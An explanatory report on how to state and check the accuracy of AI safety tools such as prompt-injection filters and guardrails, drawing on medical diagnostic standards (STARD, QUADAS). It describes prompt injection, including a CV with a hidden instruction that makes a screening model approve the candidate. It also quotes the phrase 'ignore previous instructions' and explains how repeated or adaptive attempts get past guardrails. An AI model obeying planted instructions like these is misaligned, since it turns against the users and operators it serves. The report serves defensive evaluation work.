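# Reporting standards for the validity claims of AI safety tools

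## What a claim about a safety tool says, and how to read its numbers

An AI safety tool is software that detects, blocks or flags unsafe inputs, outputs, actions or files in an AI system. Companies place these tools around large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because the models sometimes comply with harmful requests or follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a document. Vendors and researchers tend to sum up a tool's performance in one figure, such as "98 percent accurate" or "0 percent attack success". Two tools with the same figure can perform very differently in use, because the figure depends on which cases the testers chose, how they scored them and how hard they tried to get past the tool.

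An input filter allows or blocks messages and documents before they reach the model, and an output filter allows or blocks the model's answers before they reach the user. An action checker allows or blocks the steps an agent (a model that can operate other software) is about to carry out, such as deleting a file. These three tools work while the model runs and are usually called guardrails. Scanners check an item before anyone uses it. A scanner of model files checks whether a downloaded model carries malicious code, and a scanner of agent skills checks whether a skill, a package of instructions and scripts for an agent, is safe to install. A detector of AI-written text classifies a passage as written by a person or a model.

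### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Many claims about guardrails concern two attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model does so. This is indirect injection, because the candidate has no access to the system. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in.

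A jailbreak, by contrast, aims to get content that the model's safety training taught it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, point out that jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, but neither category contains the other. Someone who gets a translation tool to write computer code has injected a prompt but has broken only the application's rules. A bare model has no application instructions to override, so coaxing forbidden content out of it is only a jailbreak. Products don't always keep the two separate. Cloud APIM's *Prompt injection*, the documentation for a filter of that name, lists jailbreak attempts among the things the filter detects. A published rate for "prompt injections" may therefore include both.

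### The parts of a validity claim

A validity claim is a statement that a tool does a stated job, to a stated degree, under stated conditions. Medicine has a reporting standard, STARD, for such claims about diagnostic tests. A complete claim about a safety tool has seven parts, and "blocks 99% of prompt injections" leaves out most of them.

| Part | What it has to give | What the sentence supplies |
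|---|---|---|
| Tool version | The release, its settings and any other model it relies on | Nothing |
| Job | What the tool decides, and at which point in the system | The word "blocks" |
| Cases | The attacks and harmless items in the test, their number and origin | The words "prompt injections" |
| Reference standard | The method that decides the right answer for each case | Nothing |
| Threshold | The score at which the tool acts | Nothing |
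| Attacker | Who made the attacks, with what knowledge and how many tries | Nothing |
| Result | Error rates on attacks and on harmless items, with counts | One rate, for attacks only |

A tool's version matters because the tool can change while its product name stays the same. For example, the Cloud APIM filter sends the user's messages to a second language model chosen by the operator, so changing that model changes the tool. The tool's placement also matters. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, found that the same detection model raised markedly fewer false alarms when it read the main model's answer as well as the user's input.

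A claim about a safety tool needs to state the tool's job because "blocked" has at least two meanings. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) counts an attack as successful when the detector labels it harmless and lets it through. It does not test whether the model behind the detector then obeys the attack. Other researchers measure harm from the whole system, where an attack can get past the filter and still fail, so their percentages are not comparable with those in *PIDS-Bench*.

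The reference standard is easy to forget because it is usually built into a dataset's labels, but it can change a result substantially. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, hand-checked 40 model answers that an automated judge had marked harmful. Only 3 met their stricter test of whether the answer would help someone do harm.

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the tool acts on it. Cloud APIM's filter scores messages from 0 to 100 and by default blocks those above 90, although its scale describes 50 as potentially an injection. An operator who lowers the threshold to 50 will block at least as many attacks, but will probably block more harmless messages too. The chosen threshold and the resulting error rates are the tool's operating point. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that detector performance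 is highly sensitive to the threshold rule and the make-up of the test set, so there is good reason to distrust any rate reported without that information.

David C warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. A language model has no built-in boundary between data and instructions. Attackers can also rephrase an attack without limit, so a percentage of attacks stopped can only refer to a particular set of attempts.

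### Four outcomes and four rates

Every test of a tool sorts cases into four cells.

| | Case is an attack | Case is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags it | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Tool passes it | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers also call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the tool flags, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, TN / (TN + FP). The false positive rate is one minus specificity, or FP / (FP + TN). Each of these three measures is calculated from a single column of the table, so the proportion of attacks to harmless cases does not affect it. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged cases that are attacks, TP / (TP + FP). It is calculated from the top row and depends heavily on how common attacks are.

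A tool can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everything, so sensitivity and the false positive rate mean little separately. LatticeFlow AI, an evaluation company, publishes both. In its illustration, a guardrail raises the share of attacks blocked on the model Qwen 3 32B from about a quarter to about 99%, and wrongly blocks 1 in 100 harmless prompts. The starting figure lets readers see how much of the protection comes from the guardrail.

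If a tool times out or returns an error, the result is indeterminate, and the tester has to choose how to count it. Suppose a tool flags 90 of 100 attacks, misses 5 and gives no verdict on 5. Its sensitivity is 90% if the tester includes the 5 without a verdict in the denominator and 94.7% if the tester drops them.

### Why rare attacks swamp good tools

The base rate is the share of all cases in real use that are truly bad. If 100 of one million requests are attacks, a tool with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches about 95 of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 9,999.

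| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Positive predictive value | about 0.9% | about 8.7% |

In the first column, fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests is an attack. The tool's overall accuracy of 99.0% does not show this, and a tool that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.99%.

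The arithmetic is simplest with odds. The odds that a flagged case is an attack equal the odds before the flag, multiplied by the sensitivity and divided by the false positive rate. Here the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 and the multiplier is 0.95 / 0.01, or 95. Perfect sensitivity would raise the multiplier only to 100 and the predictive value to just under 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise the multiplier to 950.

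The base-rate problem has been known in computer security since at least 2000, when Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied an argument from medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, only about 1% of positive results from a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity are correct. (LatticeFlow AI's illustration uses the same two rates.) Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, two-thirds of its alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% at 1 in 1,000. The false alarm rate was the limiting factor, and Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring the alarms.

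How rare prompt injections are depends on where the tool is used. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. At that rate, the 95%/99% tool would raise roughly a thousand false alarms for each true one. When Google scanned the web for injections in April 2026, false positives overwhelmed the search. Many came from research papers and security articles that quote injections to explain them. Injections are presumably much more common in a public chatbot whose users enjoy trying to break it.

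Test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks. In the pooled benchmark of *From Detection to Decision* (2026), attacks made up 88.2% of the cases, and the 95%/99% tool would have a predictive value of 99.9%. Shire and Kim recalculated the precision of one of their detectors for two mixtures, keeping its error rates fixed. Precision was 0.893 with 90 harmless inputs to every 10 attacks, and 0.070 with 999 harmless inputs to every attack.

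False alarms can far outnumber correct flags even when faults are not extremely rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that look for faulty citations, estimates that at a base rate of 2%, a checker built on GPT-5.1 would have a predictive value of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flagged references would be false alarms. By the odds formula, a flag from that checker only about doubles the odds that the reference is faulty.

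A tool with a low predictive value can still be useful. A hundred false alarms per attack may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a quick second check, but probably not if it blocks a customer.

### Curves and the area under them

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a tool's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would accept, it can be high even when the tool catches few attacks at the threshold in use. Tehabsim and colleagues found that one jailbreak detector had an AUC of 0.942 against a family of attacks but caught only 11.4% of them at a threshold meant to allow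 5% false positives. The missed attacks scored just below that threshold, so lowering it enough to raise the actual false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection to 100%.

The 5% false-positive rate may not hold in real use. To set such a threshold, a tester scores a batch of harmless prompts and picks the value that only the top 5% exceed. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with curated prompts, then ran the same detector on prompts from real users. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the language model it was guarding.

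### Intervals, and what zero failures can prove

Any measured rate also depends partly on chance, because it comes from a sample. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 0% and 100%; for 99 attacks blocked out of 100, it gives an upper end above 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, runs from 94.6% to 99.8% for the same result. For 9,900 blocked out of 10,000, which is also 99%, it runs from 98.8% to 99.2%. No interval accounts for kinds of attack missing from the sample, a limit that Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge for their own.

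A test with no failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a tool has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is 3.0% after a hundred clean trials and 0.3% after a thousand, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that its guardrail, LLaDA-Guard, wrongly flagged none of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in three test sets. One error in a set would have counted as 0.88%, so each set had about 113 prompts, which gives a bound of 2.6%. Pooling the three sets lowers the bound to 0.9%, which still allows about 9,000 false alarms in a million such prompts. The same caution applies to a commissioned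 test of Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, in which no attacks succeeded. The formula also assumes that trials are independent, and a hundred rewordings of one attack are closer to one trial than to a hundred.

### Attackers, case mix and meaning

A threat model specifies who the attackers are, what they want, what they know, what they can access and how many attempts they get. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only query the model from those who control web pages it reads, part of its training data, or the model itself. An attacker's knowledge can range from almost nothing to all of the model's parameters.

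A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker observes the tool and adjusts. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because defences that look strong against existing attacks often fail quickly against unforeseen ones.

The spectrum of a test set is its mix of easy, hard, typical and unusual cases. Spectrum bias is the error in estimated accuracy that arises when this mix differs from the mix in actual use. It is separate from the base-rate problem, because a test set can have the right proportion of attacks even if those attacks are far too easy.

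Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its publisher says it measures. If most attacks in a test set contain the phrase "ignore previous instructions", a filter that only searches for those words will score well, and a score presented as measuring injection detection will actually measure phrase-matching.

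## How medicine reports the accuracy of diagnostic tests

Medical researchers have studied misleading accuracy figures for about fifty years. They wrote the STARD reporting standard and measured how much common faults in a study exaggerate its results. A diagnostic test works much like an AI safety tool, in that it flags some cases and passes others. Researchers compare its results with a reference standard, such as a biopsy. They call the test under study the index test and the disease it is meant to detect the target condition.

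### How researchers identified spectrum bias

Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) is a protein that some tumours release into the blood. In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett tell the history of the CEA test as a warning to doctors. In a 1969 study, 35 of 36 people with known advanced cancer of the colon or rectum had raised CEA levels, a sensitivity of 97%. Healthy people and patients with various other conditions had much lower levels, so the test looked promising for diagnosis and perhaps for screening. Later studies included patients with less advanced colorectal cancer, other cancers or other gut disorders, and the test's accuracy fell so far that doctors stopped using it to diagnose or screen for colorectal cancer.

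A bigger sample of the same kind would have narrowed the 95% Wilson interval (86% to 99.5% for 35 out of 36), but it would not have prevented the mistake, because it would still have included no early cancers.

The CEA test remains useful for monitoring patients known to have colorectal cancer. NHS Scotland tells family doctors not to order it for diagnosis, because hepatitis, pancreatitis and other benign conditions also raise CEA, and a normal level does not rule cancer out. In one Scottish health board, 93% of primary care requests for the test were inappropriate.

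Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many tests proved worthless after an optimistic start. In the investigations they reviewed, the two main faults were studying too narrow a range of sick and well people and letting the test result and the final diagnosis influence each other. One of their two examples was the test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA). Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that the 1978 paper did not use the phrase "spectrum bias". They prefer "spectrum effect", because a test's performance really does vary between groups of people, and the mistake is to apply one group's figure to another.

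Lachs and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, measured this variation for a urine dipstick. They studied 366 consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic whose doctors wanted to confirm or exclude a urinary tract infection. Before the test, the doctors recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the chance of infection. Laboratory staff who did not know those estimates then ran the dipstick and a urine culture, the reference standard. With the same laboratory and the same threshold, the dipstick caught 92% of infections (95% confidence interval 82% to 98%) among the 107 patients with an estimated chance above 50%, and 56% among the other 259.

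Usher-Smith and colleagues explain why a test's measured accuracy depends on who is in the study. Doctors diagnose many diseases by applying a cutoff to a continuous measure, such as blood sugar. Measurements contain errors, so people whose true value is close to the cutoff are the most likely to be misclassified. A study that recruits only people far from the cutoff will find few mistakes. In one of their simulations, 20% of people had the disease and everyone's values formed a single bell curve. The test had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When the sick and the well formed two separate humps, with the same 20% sick, the figures rose to 98% and 99%.

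A predictive value calculated with the correct base rate can still be wrong, because a test's measured sensitivity and specificity can depend on who was tested. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection, which 10% of the relevant patients have. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. With the 10% base rate, those figures give a positive predictive value of 78%. Another study tested the general population and reported 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which give a positive predictive value of 50% at the same base rate.

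The example also qualifies the rule that sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the base rate. The rule holds arithmetically, but the mix of cases often changes with the base rate, which can change a test's sensitivity and specificity. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a statistically significant link between how common a disease was and the test's sensitivity or specificity.

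### How much study design inflates accuracy

To compare study designs, researchers need a single measure of accuracy. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease, divided by the odds of a positive result in people without it:

diagnostic odds ratio = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN)

A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 81. Researchers divide the ratio in studies with a particular flaw by the ratio in studies of the same test without it. If the result, called the relative diagnostic odds ratio, is above 1, the flawed studies report higher accuracy.

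Lijmer and colleagues (*JAMA*, 1999) applied this method to 218 test evaluations from 184 studies. Only 15 of the evaluations met all eight of their quality criteria. The last column of the table below converts each ratio into the sensitivity and specificity that a study might report if the true values were both 90% and the flaw inflated both equally.

| Flaw in the study | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | Reported sensitivity and specificity |
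|---|---|---|
| Sick patients and a separate control group | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 94.0% |
| Different reference tests for positive and negative results | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 93.0% |
| No criteria given for the test | 1.7 (1.1–2.5) | 92.1% |
| No description of the people studied | 1.4 (1.1–1.7) | 91.4% |
| Reference test read with knowledge of the test result | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 91.1% |

A rise from 90% to 94% may look minor, but it increases the multiplier in the odds formula from 9 to nearly 16.

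Severe cases inflate sensitivity because they are easy to detect. Healthy controls inflate specificity because they seldom have anything that could cause a false positive. Jaeschke and colleagues write that almost any test can tell the healthy from the severely affected. Doctors need a test that can tell who has the disease among people who all look as if they might have it. A benchmark that mixes blatant jailbreaks with questions about the weather inflates sensitivity and specificity in the same way.

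A larger analysis in 2006, covering 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, had less clear-cut results. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls again had the highest apparent accuracy, with a relative ratio of 4.9, but only five studies had that design and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. The inflation was large for a test for one type of bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. The ratio was 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) for studies that did not enrol patients consecutively and 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) for those that collected data retrospectively. Some design choices lowered apparent accuracy. Studies that selected patients because a doctor had already referred them for the test had a ratio of 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9).

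The relative ratio can also fail to show a bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a flaw that raises sensitivity and lowers specificity may leave the ratio close to 1.

Separate control groups do not always visibly change accuracy estimates. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a review from November 2026, reports much the same accuracy after excluding four studies with such groups. But only five studies remained, and the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the reviewers could easily have missed a moderate bias.

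These ratios are averages over many tests, so readers cannot use them to correct a single published figure. They are more useful for identifying which details of a study readers need to know.

### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a test's result affects whether anyone checks the case against the reference standard. Jaeschke and colleagues illustrate it with PIOPED, a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Each scan fell into one of four categories: high, intermediate or low probability of a clot, or near normal. The reference standard was an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels. Because angiograms carry some risk, doctors were less willing to order one after a reassuring scan. Of the patients with low-probability or near-normal scans, 69% had an angiogram, compared with 92% of the others.

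The investigators filled much of this gap by following up 150 patients who had reassuring scans but no usable angiogram. None received anticoagulants, and none developed an evident clot within a year, so the investigators counted them as free of the disease. If a high or intermediate scan counts as positive, including these patients raises specificity from 52% (249 of 480) to 63% (399 of 630).

In PIOPED, selective checking made the scan look less specific than it was. In other studies it can make a test look more sensitive than it is, because people the test missed are not counted as false negatives if nobody checked them. A company whose staff review only the messages that a guardrail flags has an extreme form of this problem, so it can calculate the tool's predictive value but not its sensitivity.

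The follow-up had a drawback too, because it applied a different reference standard to some of the negative results. Lijmer and colleagues linked that kind of design to inflated accuracy. Jaeschke and colleagues still considered the figures that included the 150 patients the better estimate.

### What STARD 2015 covers

The original 2003 checklist of the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) had 25 items (*Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*). Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) expanded the list to 30 in *STARD 2015*. More than 300 journals endorse STARD, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*.

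**Intended use (items 3 and 27).** Authors state what the test is for, such as screening or monitoring, and whether it would replace an existing test, add to it, or be used to decide who should have it. Readers can then tell when evidence for one use is presented in support of another, as happened with CEA.

**Eligibility and recruitment (items 6 to 9, 20 and 21).** Authors report who could take part, where and when they found participants, and whether those participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series. They also report how severe the disease was in those who had it and which other conditions the rest had. These details help readers spot spectrum bias. The other conditions matter as much as the severity because they cause false alarms. For a prompt-injection detector, the equivalent would be harmless text that resembles an attack, like the security articles that caused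 many false alarms in Google's scan of the web.

Under items 10 and 11, authors describe the index test and the reference standard in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and they justify their choice of reference standard if there were alternatives. A reader can then spot an unreliable reference standard or a test that nobody else could reproduce.

**Thresholds (item 12).** Authors define the cut-off for a positive result and state whether they chose it in advance. Researchers who try twenty cut-offs and report the best one have partly fitted the test to chance features of their sample, so that cut-off will probably do worse on the next sample.

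**Blinding (item 13).** Authors report whether the people reading the test knew the reference result, and whether the people determining the reference result knew the test result. Jaeschke and colleagues describe how doctors who have seen a nodule on a CT scan then notice it on a chest X-ray where they had previously seen nothing. Similarly, someone labelling messages as attacks or harmless could be swayed by seeing the guardrail's classification.

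**Indeterminate results and missing data (items 15 and 16).** Authors explain how they counted results that were neither positive nor negative. In PIOPED, 322 of the 881 patients in the fuller count had an intermediate scan. The choice of how to treat them changes the results enormously:

| Treatment of intermediate scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as positive | 82% | 63% |
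| Counted as negative | 41% | 98% |
| Left out | 70% | 97% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the last row gives the scan's accuracy only in patients for whom it gave a clear answer. An author who reported only that row would need to state this restriction.

**Participant flow (items 19 and 22).** A diagram shows how many people entered the study and how many remained at each stage, which exposes verification bias and unexplained exclusions. For example, the table above omits another 50 PIOPED patients who had high or intermediate scans but no usable angiogram. Because Jaeschke and colleagues knew this number, they were able to judge that the missing patients were too few to change the conclusions much. Authors also report the time between the test and the reference standard, because a patient's condition could change during it.

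**Results (items 17, 18, 23 and 24).** Authors report the full cross-tabulation of test results against reference results, with confidence intervals, the planned sample size and any subgroup analyses. Readers can use the cross-tabulation to calculate rates that the authors left out. The PIOPED percentages above come from such a table.

**Registration, protocol and funding (items 28 to 30).** A reader who has the protocol can check whether the authors changed their analysis after seeing the data. The funding item covers who paid and the funder's role, which helps readers spot possible conflicts of interest.

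### What STARD-AI adds

Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, argued that STARD 2015 was not enough for tests that use AI. Studies were often unclear about how the researchers had processed their data and developed their model, and many used unfamiliar performance measures. Researchers also used "validation" inconsistently, some to mean tuning a model during development and others to mean testing the finished model on new patients.

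The team reviewed the literature, surveyed 80 experts and held a discussion with patients and members of the public. A panel then rated the proposed items over several rounds, using the Delphi method. Items that at least 75% of the panel rated important or very important went forward to a final meeting. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published the finished guideline, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025. They report that over 240 people took part in the consensus process. The checklist has 18 new or modified items in addition to those of STARD 2015.

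The additions concern the data, the AI system, its evaluation, and algorithmic bias and fairness. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a 2026 guide for dental researchers, lists the main topics as the origin of the dataset, annotation, preprocessing, algorithm development, external evaluation, fairness and transparency. Annotation matters because the annotators' labels often serve as the reference standard. External evaluation tests the system on data from another source, such as a different hospital, and can reveal that a model relies on features specific to one clinic, such as the look of images from its scanner. Fairness items address whether accuracy is poor for some groups of patients even when it is good on average.

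The 2021 protocol also listed dataset partitioning, the division of data into parts for training and testing, as a topic for the panel. If both parts contain scans of the same patient, the model may do well on the test by recognising the patient. A prompt injection detector has the same advantage when the test attacks are reworded versions of attacks in its training data.

*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a 2026 review, lists several limitations of STARD-AI. The extra items make it longer, which may discourage authors from using it, and rapid changes in AI could make it outdated. STARD-AI will also have little effect unless researchers, journals and regulators adopt it.

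### Good reporting and good design

A paper can satisfy every item in STARD and still describe a bad study. The EQUATOR Network warns against using STARD to judge a study's quality and recommends other tools for that, including *QUADAS-2*. Reviewers use QUADAS-2 to judge the risk of bias in patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. For the first three, they also judge applicability, which is how well the study matches the question they want to answer. A study of hospital patients could have a low risk of bias but not apply well to a family doctor's patients.

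*Mapping the degenerating intervertebral disc*, a review of research on spinal discs, reproduces the questions that reviewers answer in QUADAS-2, including whether the researchers enrolled a consecutive or random sample, avoided a case-control design and set the threshold in advance. Authors who report that they used a convenience sample and chose the threshold afterwards have complied with STARD on both points, but a reviewer using QUADAS-2 would count both against them.

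Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues introduced *QUADAS-3* in February 2026, and the University of Bristol now recommends it for systematic reviews. Reviewers first describe an ideal trial that would answer their question. They then judge each accuracy estimate separately, whereas with QUADAS-2 they made a single judgement for the whole study. This change is sensible for papers with many results, because one figure may come from a representative sample and another from a handful of hand-picked cases.

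The faults that Ransohoff and Feinstein described are still common. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, a 2026 review of a tissue stain for a cancer mutation, applied QUADAS-3 to 28 accuracy estimates and found a high risk of bias in the choice of participants for 20 of them. It also found thresholds chosen after the fact, selective checking and the exclusion of equivocal results.

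### Whether checklists have improved reporting

Reporting has improved since 2003, although it is hard to tell how much of this is due to STARD. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) summarise the earlier research in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*. A 2014 meta-analysis found a small improvement after STARD came out, and a 2017 study of radiology papers found better adherence in journals that had adopted it.

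The journal *Radiology* made STARD mandatory. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compares 39 of its articles from 2015 with 27 from 2019, when the rule was in force. The share that described the type of patient series rose sharply, from 56% to 93%, but the share that gave the setting, location and dates rose only from 56% to 63%. A before-and-after comparison this small cannot separate the effect of the rule from a general trend.

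Without enforcement, many authors ignore the checklist. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* covers 74 studies of point-of-care ultrasound, which reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Only five cited STARD in their methods.

McGenity and colleagues screened 3,488 abstracts from two pathology conferences in 2019 and found 51 that reported the diagnostic accuracy of an AI system. They scored these 51 against the 11 items of STARD for Abstracts, a short version of the checklist that neither conference had adopted. The abstracts contained 5.8 of the items on average, and none contained more than nine.

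| Item | Abstracts that reported it (of 51) |
|---|---|
| Index test and reference standard | 35 |
| Numbers with and without the target condition | 28 |
| Prospective or retrospective data | 20 |
| Eligibility criteria and setting | 9 |
| Consecutive, random or convenience series | 8 |
| Accuracy with a measure of precision | 8 |
| Registration | 0 |

Every abstract contained some measure of accuracy. Across the abstracts there were 30 different measures, and the most common was overall accuracy, in 30 abstracts. Only 10 gave sensitivity and 11 gave specificity. Some of the missing details may have been in a longer paper, but many readers see only the abstract, and STARD for Abstracts is designed to fit within the usual 200 to 300 words.

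### Where the analogy with medicine breaks down

None of STARD 2015's 30 items concerns an opponent who studies a test and adapts to it, so medicine has no counterpart to the threat model. Diseases do not adapt in this way, though there are partial exceptions. Microbes occasionally mutate in ways that a test misses, and a heavy drinker can lie on an alcohol questionnaire. But the mutations are not planned, and a patient who lies rarely gets many attempts with feedback after each.

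Repeated attempts alone can make a sensitivity figure misleading. Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of attacks and attempts are independent. The chance that an attacker gets at least one of k attempts through is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. An attacker who learns from failures will do better, while one who keeps sending trivial variations of a blocked message will do worse. Sensitivity can also fall after publication without any change to the tool, because attackers have found out how it works.

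Sampling is also harder for AI safety tools than for diagnostic tests. Lachs and colleagues could enrol consecutive patients from an emergency department, but nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks. Logs of real traffic are the nearest substitute, but they cover only past attacks, and verification bias affects them whenever staff check only the flagged messages.

Most ordinary users are not trying to set off a false alarm or avoid one, so researchers can measure specificity much as they would in medicine. They can take a consecutive or random sample of real messages and have people label them without seeing the tool's output. These methods work well for measuring the false positive rate, which is the limiting factor when attacks are rare.

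The medical rules are still necessary for reporting sensitivity. Evaluators of safety tools have as much reason as medical researchers to describe the cases, fix the threshold in advance, account for indeterminate results and publish the full cross-tabulation. A high score on a fixed set of attacks is evidence about attacks of that kind, just as the result of 35 out of 36 was evidence about advanced cancer. To support a claim about attackers who adapt, evaluators also need a threat model and an adaptive test.

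## Prompt-injection detectors tested on familiar data

Developers often test a prompt-injection detector on examples they held back from training. These examples still come from the same datasets as the training examples and share their layout and phrasing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much this familiarity raises the detector's score.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Fomin assembled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples were harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless samples included general questions, business requests and emails from the energy company Enron. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 for testing.

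The detectors were linear probes. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer turns the text into lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results to get a score. Fomin's main probe used 4,096 activations from the last layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the end of the user's message.

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the tester shuffles all the samples together, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been the test set once. Nearly every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO), the tester removes one whole dataset, trains on the others and tests on the missing one:

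LODO(i) = Metric(f(−i), D(i))

Here D(i) is the dataset left out, f(−i) is the classifier trained on all the others, and the metric can be accuracy or AUC. The tester leaves out each dataset in turn. This procedure was already standard in research on how well models perform on new kinds of data, and Fomin applied it to malicious prompts.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in LODO, which means the share of attack–harmless pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On the datasets' official test sets, the AUC was 0.997, so testing on them did not reveal the problem either.

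The LODO AUC was 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points between cross-validation and LODO, although the published AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9. All four cross-validation scores were between 0.996 and 0.999, so they did not reveal how much worse the Qwen probes would do on unfamiliar data.

Some of the fall in AUC may come from the way Fomin combined the results. A dataset of nothing but attacks has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales may not match. Accuracy on individual datasets avoids this problem. Six datasets had official test portions, which allow a comparison:

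| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy when in training | Accuracy when left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Password-extraction attacks | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
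| safeguard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and deepset's test portion has only 116, so the small gaps are imprecise.

In the Enron row, false alarms on ordinary emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A likely reason is that most of the other emails in the collection came from two sets of injection attacks. Without Enron, the probe had seen very few harmless emails and could have learned to treat the email format as a sign of an attack.

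### How a dataset can give away the answer

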